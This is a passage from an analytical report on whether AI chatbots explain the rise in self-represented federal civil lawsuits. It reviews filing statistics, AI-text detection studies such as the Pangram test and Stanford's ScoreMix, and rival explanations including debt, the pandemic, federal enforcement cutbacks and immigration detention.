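*Y* is the self-represented share in a given quarter, *t* is the number of that quarter, and *T* is the quarter in which the new period begins. *D* is 0 before *T* and 1 from then on, so the terms containing it matter only in the later period. The model then estimates four numbers:

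- *a* is the level at the start of the data.
- *b* is the slope of the original trend.
- *c* is any sudden jump at the time of the event.
- *d* is the change in slope afterward.

If people had rushed to the courts as soon as ChatGPT appeared, *c* would be large. Cohen-Sasson estimates it at 1.09 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.171. Even if there had been no jump, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about one time in six. The change in slope is much clearer, at 0.729 points per quarter with a p-value below 0.001, or 0.727 points after controlling for the pandemic.

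The share rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT's release and by about three points a year afterward. The data end ten quarters after January to March 2023, the first full quarter following the release. In the model, the share is by then a little over eight points above the earlier trend (1.09 + 10 × 0.729).

Cohen-Sasson notes that one would expect a gradual acceleration if people took up a new tool over several years. But the model does not show that the tool was the cause, because anything else that pushed filings up after 2022 would appear in the same coefficient. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued in a straight line, and it is based on only eleven full quarters of later data.

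Cohen-Sasson also checked whether the rise came from changes in where people sue and what they sue over. Before ChatGPT there were about 13 self-represented plaintiffs for every 100 represented cases, and afterward about 21, so the odds of self-representation rose by a factor of 1.6. With the district and broad type of case held constant, the odds rose by a factor of 1.36. Some of the growth therefore reflects a shift toward courts and types of case where self-representation was already more common, but most of it remains after the adjustment.

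### Did cases with lawyers decline?

The number of cases filed by lawyers should fall as self-represented cases rise if chatbots were leading people to drop their lawyers, but hold steady if the new plaintiffs would otherwise have stayed out of court. The sources give three different accounts of what happened.

Shah and Levy describe represented filings as "essentially constant." Georgetown Law says the same paper shows them rising by nearly 8% from 2020 to 2025. Cohen-Sasson finds a 3.2% decline, from 31,654 a quarter before ChatGPT to 30,637 after.

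All three can be right, because represented filings vary so much from year to year that the answer depends on the years chosen. In the official table without Northern Florida, they rose by 21% between FY2022 and FY2025 but fell by 4% between FY2023 and FY2025.

The same problem affects Shah and Levy's finding that self-represented cases account for 59% of the growth in civil filings. Total filings in FY2025 were 31,170 above the average for FY2005 to FY2022, and self-represented cases made up 18,280 of that increase. Represented cases made up the other 12,890, which put them about 7% above their own average, so "essentially constant" slightly understates their growth.

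The calculation of self-represented cases' share of the growth in filings is correct, but it gives very different results for the two preceding years. The share was 17% in FY2023, because mass litigation had increased the number of represented cases. In FY2024, represented filings were below their long-run average, so self-represented cases grew by more than 8,000 while total filings grew by fewer than 1,000. The steady rise in self-represented cases, from 22,322 to 27,370 to 31,478 to 41,490, is much better evidence than their share of the growth in any one year.

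It is also unclear from the totals whether people are dropping their lawyers. If all of the roughly 19,000 self-represented cases added since FY2022 came from people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, that would have lowered represented filings by about 19,000. But represented filings have moved by more than that in each of the last three years for other reasons. Shah and Levy acknowledge that some people may have switched, and argue only that new represented cases must have outnumbered them. Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of switching in the two categories where self-representation grew fastest and found no clear ones. Represented civil rights cases also rose, while represented cases in the other category, a mixed group of claims under federal statutes, had been falling since before ChatGPT was released.

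### After September 2025

No official figure yet shows whether the rise continued in FY2026. In late November 2026, the newest civil tables listed in U.S. Courts' *Caseload Statistics Data Tables* ran to June 30, and none counted self-represented cases separately.

U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* reports 359,059 civil filings in the year to June 30, 2026. Of these, 106,497 were prisoner petitions, about twice as many as in FY2025. The other 252,562 cases were only 1% more than in FY2025. Within that total, self-represented filings could have risen or fallen by many thousands, depending on how represented filings changed.

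Most of the extra petitions probably come from immigration detainees. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal court records, counted 36,656 new civil cases in its *Civil Filings for March 2026*, 27.9% more than a year earlier. In a separate report on immigration lawsuits, TRAC describes the rise in habeas petitions as apparently unprecedented and links it to campaigns by immigrant rights lawyers against faster and wider detention.

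These petitions will complicate any update to the research. Table C-13 will count them as prisoner cases, so they should barely affect its figure for the self-represented share of non-prisoner cases. Shah and Levy's way of using the case database would add tens of thousands of them to the non-prisoner total. If lawyers filed most of them, the self-represented share of that total could fall in FY2026 even if more people than ever sued on their own.

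## Measuring AI-written text in complaints

Court records show whether a plaintiff had a lawyer, but not whether a chatbot wrote the complaint. To find out how many plaintiffs use AI, researchers have run complaints through AI-text detectors, software that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text.

A detector can flag a person's writing by mistake, and it can miss a chatbot's. Both errors affect the share of complaints it flags:

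*F* = *A* · *d* + (1 − *A*) · *e*

*F* is the share of complaints the detector flags. Researchers want to know *A*, the share that actually contain AI text. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of complaints containing AI text that the detector flags, and the false-flag rate, *e*, is the share of human-written complaints that it flags.

Researchers can estimate *e* well from complaints filed before ChatGPT was released. Almost nobody drafted lawsuits with AI then, so nearly every flag on those complaints is a mistake. The detection rate is harder to estimate, because researchers need filings that they know an AI model wrote.

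### The Pangram test

Shah and Levy used a commercial detector from Pangram Labs, which gave them access. They chose it because an earlier audit of four detectors found that only Pangram's could avoid wrongly flagging more than 1 in 200 human-written texts without losing accuracy. It missed 0.5% to 3.8% of the AI-written texts in that audit.

The researchers tested 200 federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. For each one, they picked a random day, then a random civil case from that day, and took the first document on its docket. They kept the document if the docket described it as a complaint or petition, the plaintiff was not a prisoner, and the file held at least 500 characters of text. They then removed the header that the court's filing system adds and ran the full text through Pangram, an AI-text detector.

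| Year | Complaints tested | Flagged | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 800 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.7% |
| 2023 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 2024 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 7.0% |
| 2025 | 200 | 21 | 10.5% | 7.0% to 15.5% |
| Early 2026 | 200 | 36 | 18.0% | 13.3% to 23.9% |

The intervals allow for the luck of the draw in a small sample. They use Wilson's formula, as Shah and Levy do:

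(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the flagged share, *n* is the number of complaints, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For early 2026, *p* is 0.18 and *n* is 200, which gives (0.1896 ± 0.0541) / 1.0192, or about 13% to 24%. The intervals for 2025 and 2026 overlap, so the size of the latest increase is uncertain. But chance can't plausibly explain a rise from two flagged complaints to 36.

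Shah and Levy flagged a complaint if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had generated it. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated ideas in long texts, set a much higher threshold. It used Pangram 4, which estimates the fractions of a text that are AI-written, AI-assisted and human, and counted a text as AI only if the AI-written fraction plus half of the AI-assisted fraction was at least 50%. Under that rule, a complaint with one section pasted from a chatbot would count as human. The 18% figure is therefore best read as the share of complaints with some detectable AI text, and a chatbot may have written only part of many of them.

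The sample of 1,600 documents mixes complaints by self-represented litigants with complaints by lawyers, and lawyers probably wrote most of them. The result is therefore not the share of self-represented complaints that contain AI text, although people often describe it that way. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* introduced it as evidence that a growing percentage of self-represented filings contain AI text. Georgetown Law called all 1,600 documents filings by self-represented litigants.

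Many self-represented complaints are missing from CourtListener, the archive that supplied the documents. Federal courts charge for copies of filings through an online system called PACER. When someone who has installed a free browser extension called RECAP buys a document there, the extension uploads a copy to CourtListener. Its users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and legal researchers, who have little reason to buy a stranger's complaint about a credit report.

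Pangram flagged 36 of the 200 complaints from 2026. If 30 of the 200 came from people without lawyers, a little below their share of all cases, then lawyers filed at least six of the flagged complaints.

Shah and Levy argue that the archive contains too few complaints from self-represented people, so 18% is an underestimate for federal complaints as a whole if those people use AI more than lawyers do. The only reason they could think of for the archive to contain too many was that chatbots might be encouraging users to upload drafts to it. They tried several widely used AI tools and could not get any to do so.

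### Scoring the style of self-represented complaints

Cohen-Sasson studied 12,842 complaints filed from FY2018 to FY2025, all by self-represented plaintiffs. These also came from CourtListener, so they have the same gaps. They cover only civil rights cases and the mixed group of claims under other federal statutes.

Instead of a commercial detector, Cohen-Sasson used a score that anyone can inspect. It combines three features of the writing:

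- **Sentence length.** AI models tend to write sentences of more even length than people do, so a low standard deviation counts as a sign of AI.
- **Marker words.** Some words turn up far more often in AI writing than in human writing, "delve" being the best-known example. The score uses their density in the complaint.
- **Vocabulary diversity.** A program counts the different words in each run of 50 consecutive words, divides by 50, and averages the result over the whole complaint. A high average counts as a sign of AI.

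Each complaint gets a rank between 0 and 1 on each feature, with 1 the most typical of AI. Cohen-Sasson flags a complaint if its combined score exceeds 2.25. The paper describes this score as an average, but the threshold makes sense only for a sum of the three ranks, which would mean an average rank above 0.75. A complaint that ranked 0.95 and 0.80 on two features and a near-ordinary 0.55 on vocabulary would total 2.30 and be flagged.

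Some people naturally write this way, so the score also flags some complaints filed before ChatGPT's release. Cohen-Sasson subtracts the share flagged before November 30, 2022, from the share flagged after that date. The net rise was 13.9 percentage points for freely drafted complaints, 4.3 points for complaints on court forms, and 9.8 points for both together.

Cohen-Sasson expected a smaller rise for the forms, which leave less room for pasted prose and contain printed wording that dilutes any signs of AI. The comparison also helps rule out a general change in the documents, such as better scanning, which would probably have affected both kinds. The comparison is imperfect because people choose whether to use a form, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

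The net rise is also not a direct estimate of how many people used AI. In the formula above, subtracting the false-flag rate from the flagged share leaves *A* · (*d* − *e*). Suppose, for illustration, that the score caught 60% of AI-written complaints and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. A net rise of 13.9 points would then mean that about 28% of complaints contained AI text. The true share can't be lower than the net rise unless human writing has changed.

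Cohen-Sasson reports four checks on the score. In one, the share of freely drafted complaints with a flag rose along with estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users and with Google searches for "AI". The rank correlations are 0.936 and 0.944, where 1 would mean that both series put the quarters in the same order. This is weak evidence, because any two series that climb fairly steadily for three years will correlate strongly.

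In another check, each feature of freely drafted complaints moved in the direction expected with AI use. Variation in sentence length fell by 5.8%, the density of marker words rose by 5.8%, and vocabulary diversity rose by 1.0%. The shifts are small, as they would be if only a minority of complaints changed.

The best check counts complaints that rank in the top quarter on all three features. If the features were unrelated, 1.56% of complaints would do so by chance (0.25³). Before ChatGPT, 2.08% did, or 1.33 times as many. Afterward, 8.31% did, which is 2.60 times what chance would produce given how common each feature had become. If three unrelated writing habits had each drifted, the features would have become more common without clustering in the same complaints, whereas a chatbot would introduce all three together. Cohen-Sasson presents this check as independent of the flag, but the two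 overlap, because any complaint that ranks above 0.75 on all three features must total more than 2.25.

The result also holds at other thresholds. The net rise for freely drafted complaints is 15.4 points with a threshold of 2.00 and 10.3 points with 2.50.

None of these checks used complaints known to be AI-written, so the score's detection rate is unknown. Cohen-Sasson notes that the score misses people who used a chatbot only to research, translate or lightly edit.

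Pangram flagged 5% of Shah and Levy's mixed sample (30 of 600), which covers roughly the same period, 2023 to 2025. The higher figure for self-represented complaints suggests that people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, but the two methods differ too much for the figures to measure the gap.

### Learning from fabricated citations

Researchers at Stanford University found a set of filings in which judges had caught invented citations. These filings almost certainly contain AI text. Damien Charlotin's public database of such cases now holds more than 2,000 court decisions from around the world, most involving people without lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

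Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, describes PhantomDocket, a benchmark for testing whether detectors recognize AI text in court documents. The team built it by combining filings from the database with a set of comparison documents. Two existing detectors, Pangram and EditLens, either failed to detect the AI text automatically or needed extensive tuning.

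Depending on how the researchers configured it, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, which were filed in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. AI text is hard to detect in legal writing because legal writing uses a narrower vocabulary than ordinary English and repeats stock phrases, which leaves a detector fewer clues.

The team therefore developed ScoreMix, a method for calibrating the detectors' output. It compares new complaints with two reference groups, the filings with invented citations and filings from before ChatGPT, and estimates what share more closely resemble the first group. This lets researchers estimate AI use without relying on a software company's cut-off.

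They applied it to complaints from four state courts. In Santa Clara County, which includes much of Silicon Valley, the share with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. San Francisco's share also passed a third in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Both figures exclude debt collection suits.

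Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the share of self-represented complaints in Santa Clara with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. About a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI. Focal News also reports that the Stanford team calibrated its tools on nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had identified fake citations.

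These are the best estimates of AI use in American complaints so far, because the researchers tested their tools against real AI-assisted filings. But people who cite invented cases are not typical AI users, and they are probably more likely than others to paste in a chatbot's answer unread. A complaint that a plaintiff rewrites in their own words may look more like the older ones, so the method could miss careful users. Stanford HAI calls its estimates conservative.

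The method could also overcount AI-written text. Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people without lawyers, so a detector might learn to recognize amateur legal writing instead of AI writing. The comparison documents should guard against this. The trend is also evidence against it, because people without lawyers wrote like amateurs in 2022 too, when the method found almost no AI-written text in Santa Clara.

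The 72% figure doesn't apply directly to federal court, because Santa Clara's plaintiffs live in a center of the technology industry and state courts have simpler rules. Cohen-Sasson flagged only 14.9% of freely drafted complaints in the Ninth Circuit, the group of federal courts that includes California's, one of the lowest rates in the country. But that rate covers the period from ChatGPT's release to September 2025, and AI use has grown quickly since 2024. Running the same Pangram test on several hundred self-represented federal complaints from 2026 would be much more informative, but Shah and Levy say gaps in the archive make this difficult to do.

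### Do the detectors work on complaints?

In July 2026, before the Stanford results, Georgetown Law called AI detection "a suspect research method". It pointed out that Pangram is proprietary, so outsiders can't see how it reaches a result, and that Shah and Levy cited only one audit of its accuracy. That audit didn't include legal text, and detectors are often less accurate on subjects they weren't tested on.

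Shah and Levy's older complaints largely resolve this objection for false flags, because they serve as a test on 800 real legal documents, of which Pangram flagged one. Even at a false-flag rate of 0.7%, the top of the 95% interval, Pangram would wrongly flag only one or two complaints in 200, and it flagged 36 in early 2026. The result also shows that Pangram did not flag everything at Shah and Levy's very low cut-off, whereas one of the Stanford team's settings flagged nearly everything.

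The objection is much stronger for missed AI text, because old complaints contain no AI text and so can't be used to measure how often Pangram misses it. Pangram can do badly on specialized writing. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI in scientific texts, found that Pangram 4 recognized only 32.4% of AI-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDF files. If it caught the same proportion of AI-written complaints, the 18% that Shah and Levy found would imply a true share of about 56%. This is not an estimate, because complaints contain far fewer symbols than proofs, but it shows that the flagged share can be far below the true share.

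Georgetown Law also cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the writing of non-native English speakers. The 800 older complaints are a weaker test of this, because lawyers probably wrote most of them. If 40 came from non-native speakers without lawyers and Pangram flagged none of those, the false-flag rate for such writers could still be as high as 9%. That rate would hardly matter in a mixed sample, because it would add about one false flag to each year's 200 complaints.

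The bias against non-native speakers could matter more in a study of self-represented people alone. Cohen-Sasson subtracts the earlier flagged share, which removes a constant bias but not one that grows because more non-native speakers are suing. Some of the immigrants' suits over delays fall into the "other statutes" group that Cohen-Sasson examined. But non-native speakers may also have more reason than others to use a chatbot, in which case many of the flags would be correct. Nan Zhong, a Google software engineering manager who speaks English as a second language, told Law360 Pulse that he and his son used AI to draft discrimination complaints against four universities.

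Paraphrasing can defeat a detector. In one study that Georgetown Law cites, it cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Other research found that detectors are less accurate on texts that mix human and AI writing, as many complaints probably do. When detectors miss AI text for these reasons, researchers underestimate AI use.

The Stanford researchers expect detection to become more difficult "as language models are trained to mimic human text and style," KQED reports. If the share of complaints flagged as AI-written levels off in a few years, people may have stopped adopting AI, or AI-written text may have become harder to detect.

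Estimating the share of complaints drafted with AI is much easier than proving that a particular person used it. US Justice Department lawyers have begun using Pangram against opposing defense attorneys (Koebler, 2026, *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys*). A judge could trust a flag more when AI drafting is common. If Pangram wrongly flags 0.7% of human-written complaints, the top of the interval, one or two of the 36 flags from early 2026 would be mistakes. In 2023, when it flagged only two complaints, the same error rate could have accounted for most of them.

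## Whether AI explains the rise

OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone at once, so researchers can't compare places that had chatbots with similar places that didn't. Shah and Levy acknowledge this and call their study "necessarily descriptive". They do not claim to identify a causal effect of GPT-4 on filing, only that the rise is hard to explain unless AI played some role. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they call the increase "technology-driven". Law360 Pulse reported that AI "appears to be the driving force".

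Without a proper control group, the argument that AI explains the rise depends on whether the rise fits the pattern we would expect AI to produce. Shah and Levy mostly test this by looking at which types of case grew.

### When a lawyer is worth the price

In their model, a person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, sue alone or give up. A lawyer improves the expected result and saves the person work, so the lawyer's value to that person is:

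*V* = (expected result with a lawyer − expected result alone) + cost of doing the work alone

A person who is going to sue hires a lawyer if the lawyer's value to them, *V*, is at least the price, *p*. Suppose the man with the credit-report problem thinks a lawyer would add $4,000 to his expected recovery, and he would pay $5,000 to avoid doing the work himself. A lawyer is then worth $9,000 to him, so he hires one who charges $8,000. If a chatbot halves the work, the lawyer's value falls to $6,500 and he sues alone.

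Among all the people who bring a given type of case, let *F*(*p*) be the share for whom a lawyer is worth less than the price. This is the self-represented share. If AI lowers everyone's *V* by an amount *a*, it tips the people whose lawyers were worth between *p* and *p* + *a*, and the share changes by:

*F*(*p* + *a*) − *F*(*p*) ≈ *a* · *f*(*p*)

Here *f*(*p*) measures how many people are close to the tipping point. Shah and Levy take a high self-represented share before ChatGPT as a sign that many people were close to it, so they expect the biggest rise where self-representation was already common.

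That step needs an extra assumption, because a high share means that many people were below the price but doesn't show how many were just above it. The step is valid for a bell-shaped distribution, as long as the share is below 50%. With the logistic curve, a common choice, *f*(*p*) is proportional to the share times one minus the share, so AI would add about 3.4 times as many percentage points to a 20% share as to a 5% share (0.16 against 0.0475).

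### Simple and complex cases

To test the prediction, Shah and Levy used the codes that plaintiffs mark on the cover sheet. They ranked 86 non-prisoner codes by the share of cases that were self-represented before ChatGPT, then split them into two groups, each with about half of all cases. The 48 codes with high shares, which they call "simple", include general civil rights cases (51% self-represented), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The 38 "complex" codes include insurance (5%), product liability (4%) and patents (3%).

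After 2022, the share rose steeply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one. Moving the dividing line between the groups up or down gave similar results. The groups also differ in ways that fit the theory. The courts publish a fill-in complaint form for the types of case that make up about 63% of the simple group and none of the complex one. The plaintiff asks a judge to review a decision by an agency or another body in 30% of the complex cases and 6% of the simple ones.

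The labels "simple" and "complex" are misleading, because the researchers sorted cases by how often people had gone without a lawyer, not by difficulty. Antitrust, racketeering and medical malpractice count as simple, while car accidents count as complex. The immigrants' mandamus suits fall into both groups, because plaintiffs file them under two codes, 465 (complex) and 899 (simple). Most of the Vermont filings carry code 465, so some of the best-documented lawsuits drafted with chatbots count as complex.

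Comparing the share of self-represented cases across types of case can also mislead, because the same growth in filings can raise one share by more percentage points than another. Suppose self-represented filings rise by 80% in every type of case, while filings by lawyers stay the same. In a type where 200 of 1,000 cases were self-represented, 360 of 1,160 now are, and the share rises from 20% to 31%. In a type where 50 of 1,000 were, 90 of 1,040 now are, and the share rises from 5% to 8.7%. On a chart, the first line would rise steeply and the second would look almost flat, even if AI had no part in the growth.

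Growth in the number of cases is a fairer test. Shah and Levy report docket entries from self-represented cases in 54 courts, both per court and per case. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the number of cases per court. By this calculation, self-represented cases grew by about 88% in the simple group and about 80% in the complex group between the pre-ChatGPT average and the second quarter of 2025.

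Those two figures are so close that the gap between the simple and complex groups could be almost entirely an artifact of arithmetic. But if Vermont is one of the 54 courts, its mandamus suits would account for about half of the complex group's growth, and without them that group would have grown by only about 40%. In that case, self-representation did grow faster in the simple group, but by much less than the chart suggests.

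### Growth by type of case

Cohen-Sasson compared broader categories before and after ChatGPT's release, counting only self-represented plaintiffs. The civil rights share rose by 7.44 percentage points, from 28.16% to 35.60%, after previously falling by about 0.4 points a year. The intellectual property share hardly changed, and the immigration share fell by 3.73 points. Cohen-Sasson suggests that technical fields may be harder to enter with a general-purpose chatbot, and that people with more at stake may be more determined to find a lawyer.

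*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) makes a similar comparison using the same federal database. It also gives the number of cases in each category, which lets readers estimate how many plaintiffs represented themselves. All three authors work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI.

| Type of case | Change after ChatGPT, in points (Cohen-Sasson) | Average share, FY2010–2022 (Zhang and colleagues) | Share, FY2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | Approximate change in number of self-represented plaintiffs |
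|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other federal statutes | +8.28 | 11.2% | 21.5% | +118% |
| Civil rights | +7.44 | 26.1% | 38.5% | +101% |
| Real property | +7.23 | 20.2% | 24.7% | −16% |
| Torts (injuries and other wrongs) | +5.23 | 7.9% | 10.3% | +45% |
| Contract | +3.28 | 4.2% | 6.7% | +77% |
| Labor | +0.61 | 2.9% | 4.4% | +12% |
| Intellectual property | +0.14 | 2.9% | 3.4% | +57% |
| Social Security | −2.31 | 6.4% | 4.0% | −46% |
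| Immigration | −3.73 | 27.5% | 24.7% | +238% |

The last column multiplies each share by the number of cases, so it is only a rough guide, but it shows that the counts sometimes moved differently from the shares. The number of people suing over intellectual property without lawyers rose by more than half, from about 410 a year to 640. Their share stayed nearly flat because lawyers also filed many more of these cases. In real property, the number of self-represented plaintiffs fell, but their share rose because lawyers' filings fell even faster.

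Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rise was greatest where a plaintiff has to write a complaint from scratch, and small where representation is cheap or easy to get. Civil rights cases and the mixed group of cases under other statutes fit this pattern well, and civil rights alone accounted for more than half of the additional plaintiffs. Social Security cases fit too, because representatives whose fees are capped by law handle most of those claims. Contract cases fit badly, because Zhang and colleagues list them among the small increases even though the number of self-represented plaintiffs in them grew by about three quarters.

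The differences between case types are too large for a uniform rise to explain, and some are what one would expect if chatbots had made drafting easier. But those differences also fit other explanations, particularly in civil rights cases, which makes them weaker evidence that AI caused the rise.

### Prisoners as a comparison group

Zhang and colleagues also tried to find a control group. Prisoners file in the same courts, usually without a lawyer, and few of them can use a chatbot. The researchers took the official table for 89 districts and compared the change in the self-represented share of non-prisoner cases with the change among prisoner petitions in the same district:

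effect = (non-prisoner share in FY2025 − in FY2022) − (prisoner share in FY2025 − in FY2022)

Any change that affects both groups in a district equally, such as a clerk's office recording cases differently, cancels out. The estimated effect is 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after adjusting for the fact that the two groups were already diverging. When a hypothetical break is placed in earlier years, the largest three-year rise is 2.4 points, compared with 4.6 for FY2023 to FY2025.

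The comparison makes purely local explanations unlikely, but prisoners are a poor comparison group for everyone else. About nine in ten already sue without a lawyer, so their share has little room to rise. The non-prisoner share rose by only 5.2 points, so part of the 6.6 points probably comes from a fall in the prisoners' share, which has nothing to do with whether people outside prison use chatbots. According to U.S. Courts, lawyers filed 4,210 prisoner petitions in FY2024 and 5,598 in FY2025, a rise of a third, while petitions by prisoners without lawyers rose by 7%.

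Prisoners are also largely unaffected by other things that might lead people to sue, such as falling behind on a car loan or losing an office job. A recession or a change in consumer protection could therefore make the two groups' filings diverge, just as chatbots could.

Zhang and colleagues note that the effect grew along with ChatGPT's audience. About 40 million people used the chatbot each week in FY2023, compared with 150 million a year later and 490 million the year after that. They add that they can't use this timing to separate AI's effect from that of other gradual changes, and they do not draw a conclusion about the cause.

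### Debt, the pandemic and federal enforcement

Georgetown Law offers three rival explanations, one of which is financial hardship. American households owed $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, including $1.28 trillion on credit cards, and more low-income borrowers were falling behind. Georgetown Law argues that people who can't pay a $2,000 credit card bill get sued and can't afford a lawyer. It adds that hardship could also explain the gap between simple and complex cases, because people who own patents or shares tend to have money for lawyers.

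People sued by their creditors are defendants, but nearly all of the federal increase came from plaintiffs. Debt collection suits also mostly go to state courts.

Hardship could still matter if it left more plaintiffs unable to pay a lawyer. That might also have raised the share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers, but Cohen-Sasson found that it fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with the quarterly case counts, this implies that the number of plaintiffs with waivers grew by about 31% and the number without by about 72%. The growth therefore did not come mainly from the very poor, but it could have come from middle-income people who earn too much for a waiver and too little to pay a lawyer.

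Zhang and colleagues found no rise in California small claims through mid-2025. People file these claims on a short standard form, and lawyers generally can't appear for them. If federal lawsuits had risen because more people had grievances and less money, small claims should have risen too. A chatbot saves little work on a one-page form, so this result favors AI over hardship as the explanation. But it comes from one state and from disputes over much smaller sums.

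Georgetown Law's best evidence for hardship is the earlier rise between 2008 and 2012, which happened without chatbots. The size of that rise depends on the records used. The individual case records behind *Unchanging Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court* show the pro se share peaking at almost 14% in 2012. Zhang and colleagues found that the share in the official table, excluding Northern Florida, stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from FY2005 to FY2022, which fits Shah and Levy's description of it as stable.

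Even by the larger figure, the earlier rise was about four points, and it took four years and the worst recession in decades. The official share rose by 5.2 points in the three years after FY2022, while the economy was growing. Hardship can evidently lead people to sue without lawyers, but to explain the recent rise, much milder hardship would have needed to have a much stronger effect.

The second explanation is a post-pandemic rebound that began before ChatGPT's release. According to Cohen-Sasson, the self-represented share of plaintiffs averaged 13.06% in the last four quarters before the release, compared with a long-run average of 11.33%. Anyone who measures the rise from the long-run average therefore attributes to ChatGPT about 1.7 percentage points that came before it.

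The share still rose when measured from the higher figure. It averaged 19.59% in the last four quarters of the data, 6.5 points above the year before ChatGPT. A rebound should also slow as courts return to normal, but growth was fastest in FY2025. Some delayed claims could have arrived late, since plaintiffs often have several years to sue, but most claims from the early pandemic would have expired by then.

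Georgetown Law's third explanation is political. People may have had to sue for themselves because fewer federal agencies were suing on their behalf. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders and credit bureaus, had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions by October 2025. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation and lost 70% of its lawyers. Georgetown Law cites a court employee in Minnesota who noticed a 50% increase in non-prisoner filings starting around March 2025.

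The change of administration can't explain the beginning of the rise, because nearly half of the increase since FY2022 came before FY2025, and the new administration took office in January 2025, almost four months into that fiscal year. It could explain part of the rest. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the self-represented share of plaintiffs rose between FY2024 and FY2025 from 31.6% to 38.5% in civil rights cases and from 17.6% to 21.5% in cases under other federal statutes, a group that includes consumer credit. The share rose less in contract cases, from 6.0% to 6.7%, and in torts, from 9.7% to 10.3%.

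The late acceleration was therefore strongest in the areas where federal enforcement retreated. Their high starting shares of self-represented plaintiffs don't fully explain this, because the number of these plaintiffs for every 100 other cases rose by about 36% in civil rights that year, compared with 13% in contract and 7% in torts. But civil rights complaints are mostly narratives, which chatbots write well, so better chatbots could have produced the same pattern. Case counts alone can't separate the two explanations. The political explanation would be much stronger if many of the new plaintiffs turned out to be suing over conduct that a federal agency had just stopped pursuing.

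Shah and Levy found that filings rose almost everywhere, which counts against a local cause, such as one court's new self-help center. But the finding doesn't help distinguish between debt, the pandemic, federal policy and ChatGPT either, because all four reached the whole country.

### Immigration detention

The government's detention campaign may account for some of the growth, a possibility Georgetown Law doesn't mention. If the studies counted detainees' habeas petitions as ordinary lawsuits, a change in immigration policy could look like an effect of AI.

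The official non-prisoner figures exclude these petitions, but Shah and Levy's version of the case database includes them under code 463, which is in the simple group. Detention petitions therefore account for some of the growth in simple cases.

Immigration detainees without lawyers add little to the total. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply about 3,100 self-represented immigration plaintiffs of all kinds in FY2025. Roughly 1,000 of them were in Vermont, mostly asking for decisions on applications. That leaves at most about 2,100 detainees, or about 5% of all self-represented plaintiffs in the database that year.

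Detention makes the immigration category nearly useless as evidence about AI. The self-represented share of immigration cases in FY2025 was 2.8 percentage points below the FY2010–2022 average but 17 points above the FY2022 share. Researchers can therefore report a fall or a steep rise, depending on the baseline they choose.

The chief magistrate judge of Colorado's federal court predicts that civil filings there will double this year because of both detainee petitions and AI-assisted lawsuits, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026). Because both kinds of case are arriving at once, a judge can't easily tell how much of the workload comes from chatbots.

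### New litigants or former clients

If AI did cause some of the rise, it could have done so by helping people who would otherwise not have sued, or by leading people to sue without a lawyer they would otherwise have hired. Georgetown Law criticizes Shah and Levy for treating both as equally plausible without examining either.

The paper's formula for the self-represented share holds the set of lawsuits fixed, so the only people it counts as switching to self-representation are those who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. The wider model also includes people who would have given up but sue alone because AI makes that more attractive, but the formula leaves them out.

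Zhang and colleagues' model shows both groups at once. A person sues alone if the value of the claim, *v*, falls within this range:

(1 − *r*) · *d* / *s* ≤ *v* ≤ (*p* − (1 − *r*) · *d*) / (*w* − *s*)

Here *d* is the cost of drafting without help, *r* is the fraction of that cost that AI removes, and *p* is the lawyer's price. The chance of success is *s* without a lawyer and *w* with one. A claim below the range isn't worth filing, and a claim above it is worth hiring a lawyer for.

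Suppose drafting takes time and effort worth $2,000, a lawyer costs $12,000, and the chance of success is 20% alone and 50% with a lawyer. Without AI, people sue alone over claims worth between $10,000 and about $33,300. If AI halves the time and effort of drafting, the range becomes $5,000 to about $36,700. People with claims worth $5,000 to $10,000 are new litigants, while those with claims worth about $33,300 to $36,700 would otherwise have hired lawyers. Small claims are probably more common than large ones, so in this example most of the growth in lawsuits without lawyers would come from new litigants.

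In both models, anyone who pays the price can have a lawyer. But in civil rights and employment cases, lawyers often work for a share of the winnings and turn down cases that look weak or small. People whom every lawyer has refused could not have sued with one, so those suing alone in these areas are more likely to be new litigants than the models imply.

The civil rights figures support the same conclusion. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 10,100 more civil rights cases in FY2025 than the annual average for FY2010–2022, while other civil rights cases rose by about 3,700. If all of the additional self-represented plaintiffs would have hired lawyers without AI, lawyers' civil rights filings would have grown by almost half. That could have happened, but a large number of new litigants is a simpler explanation.

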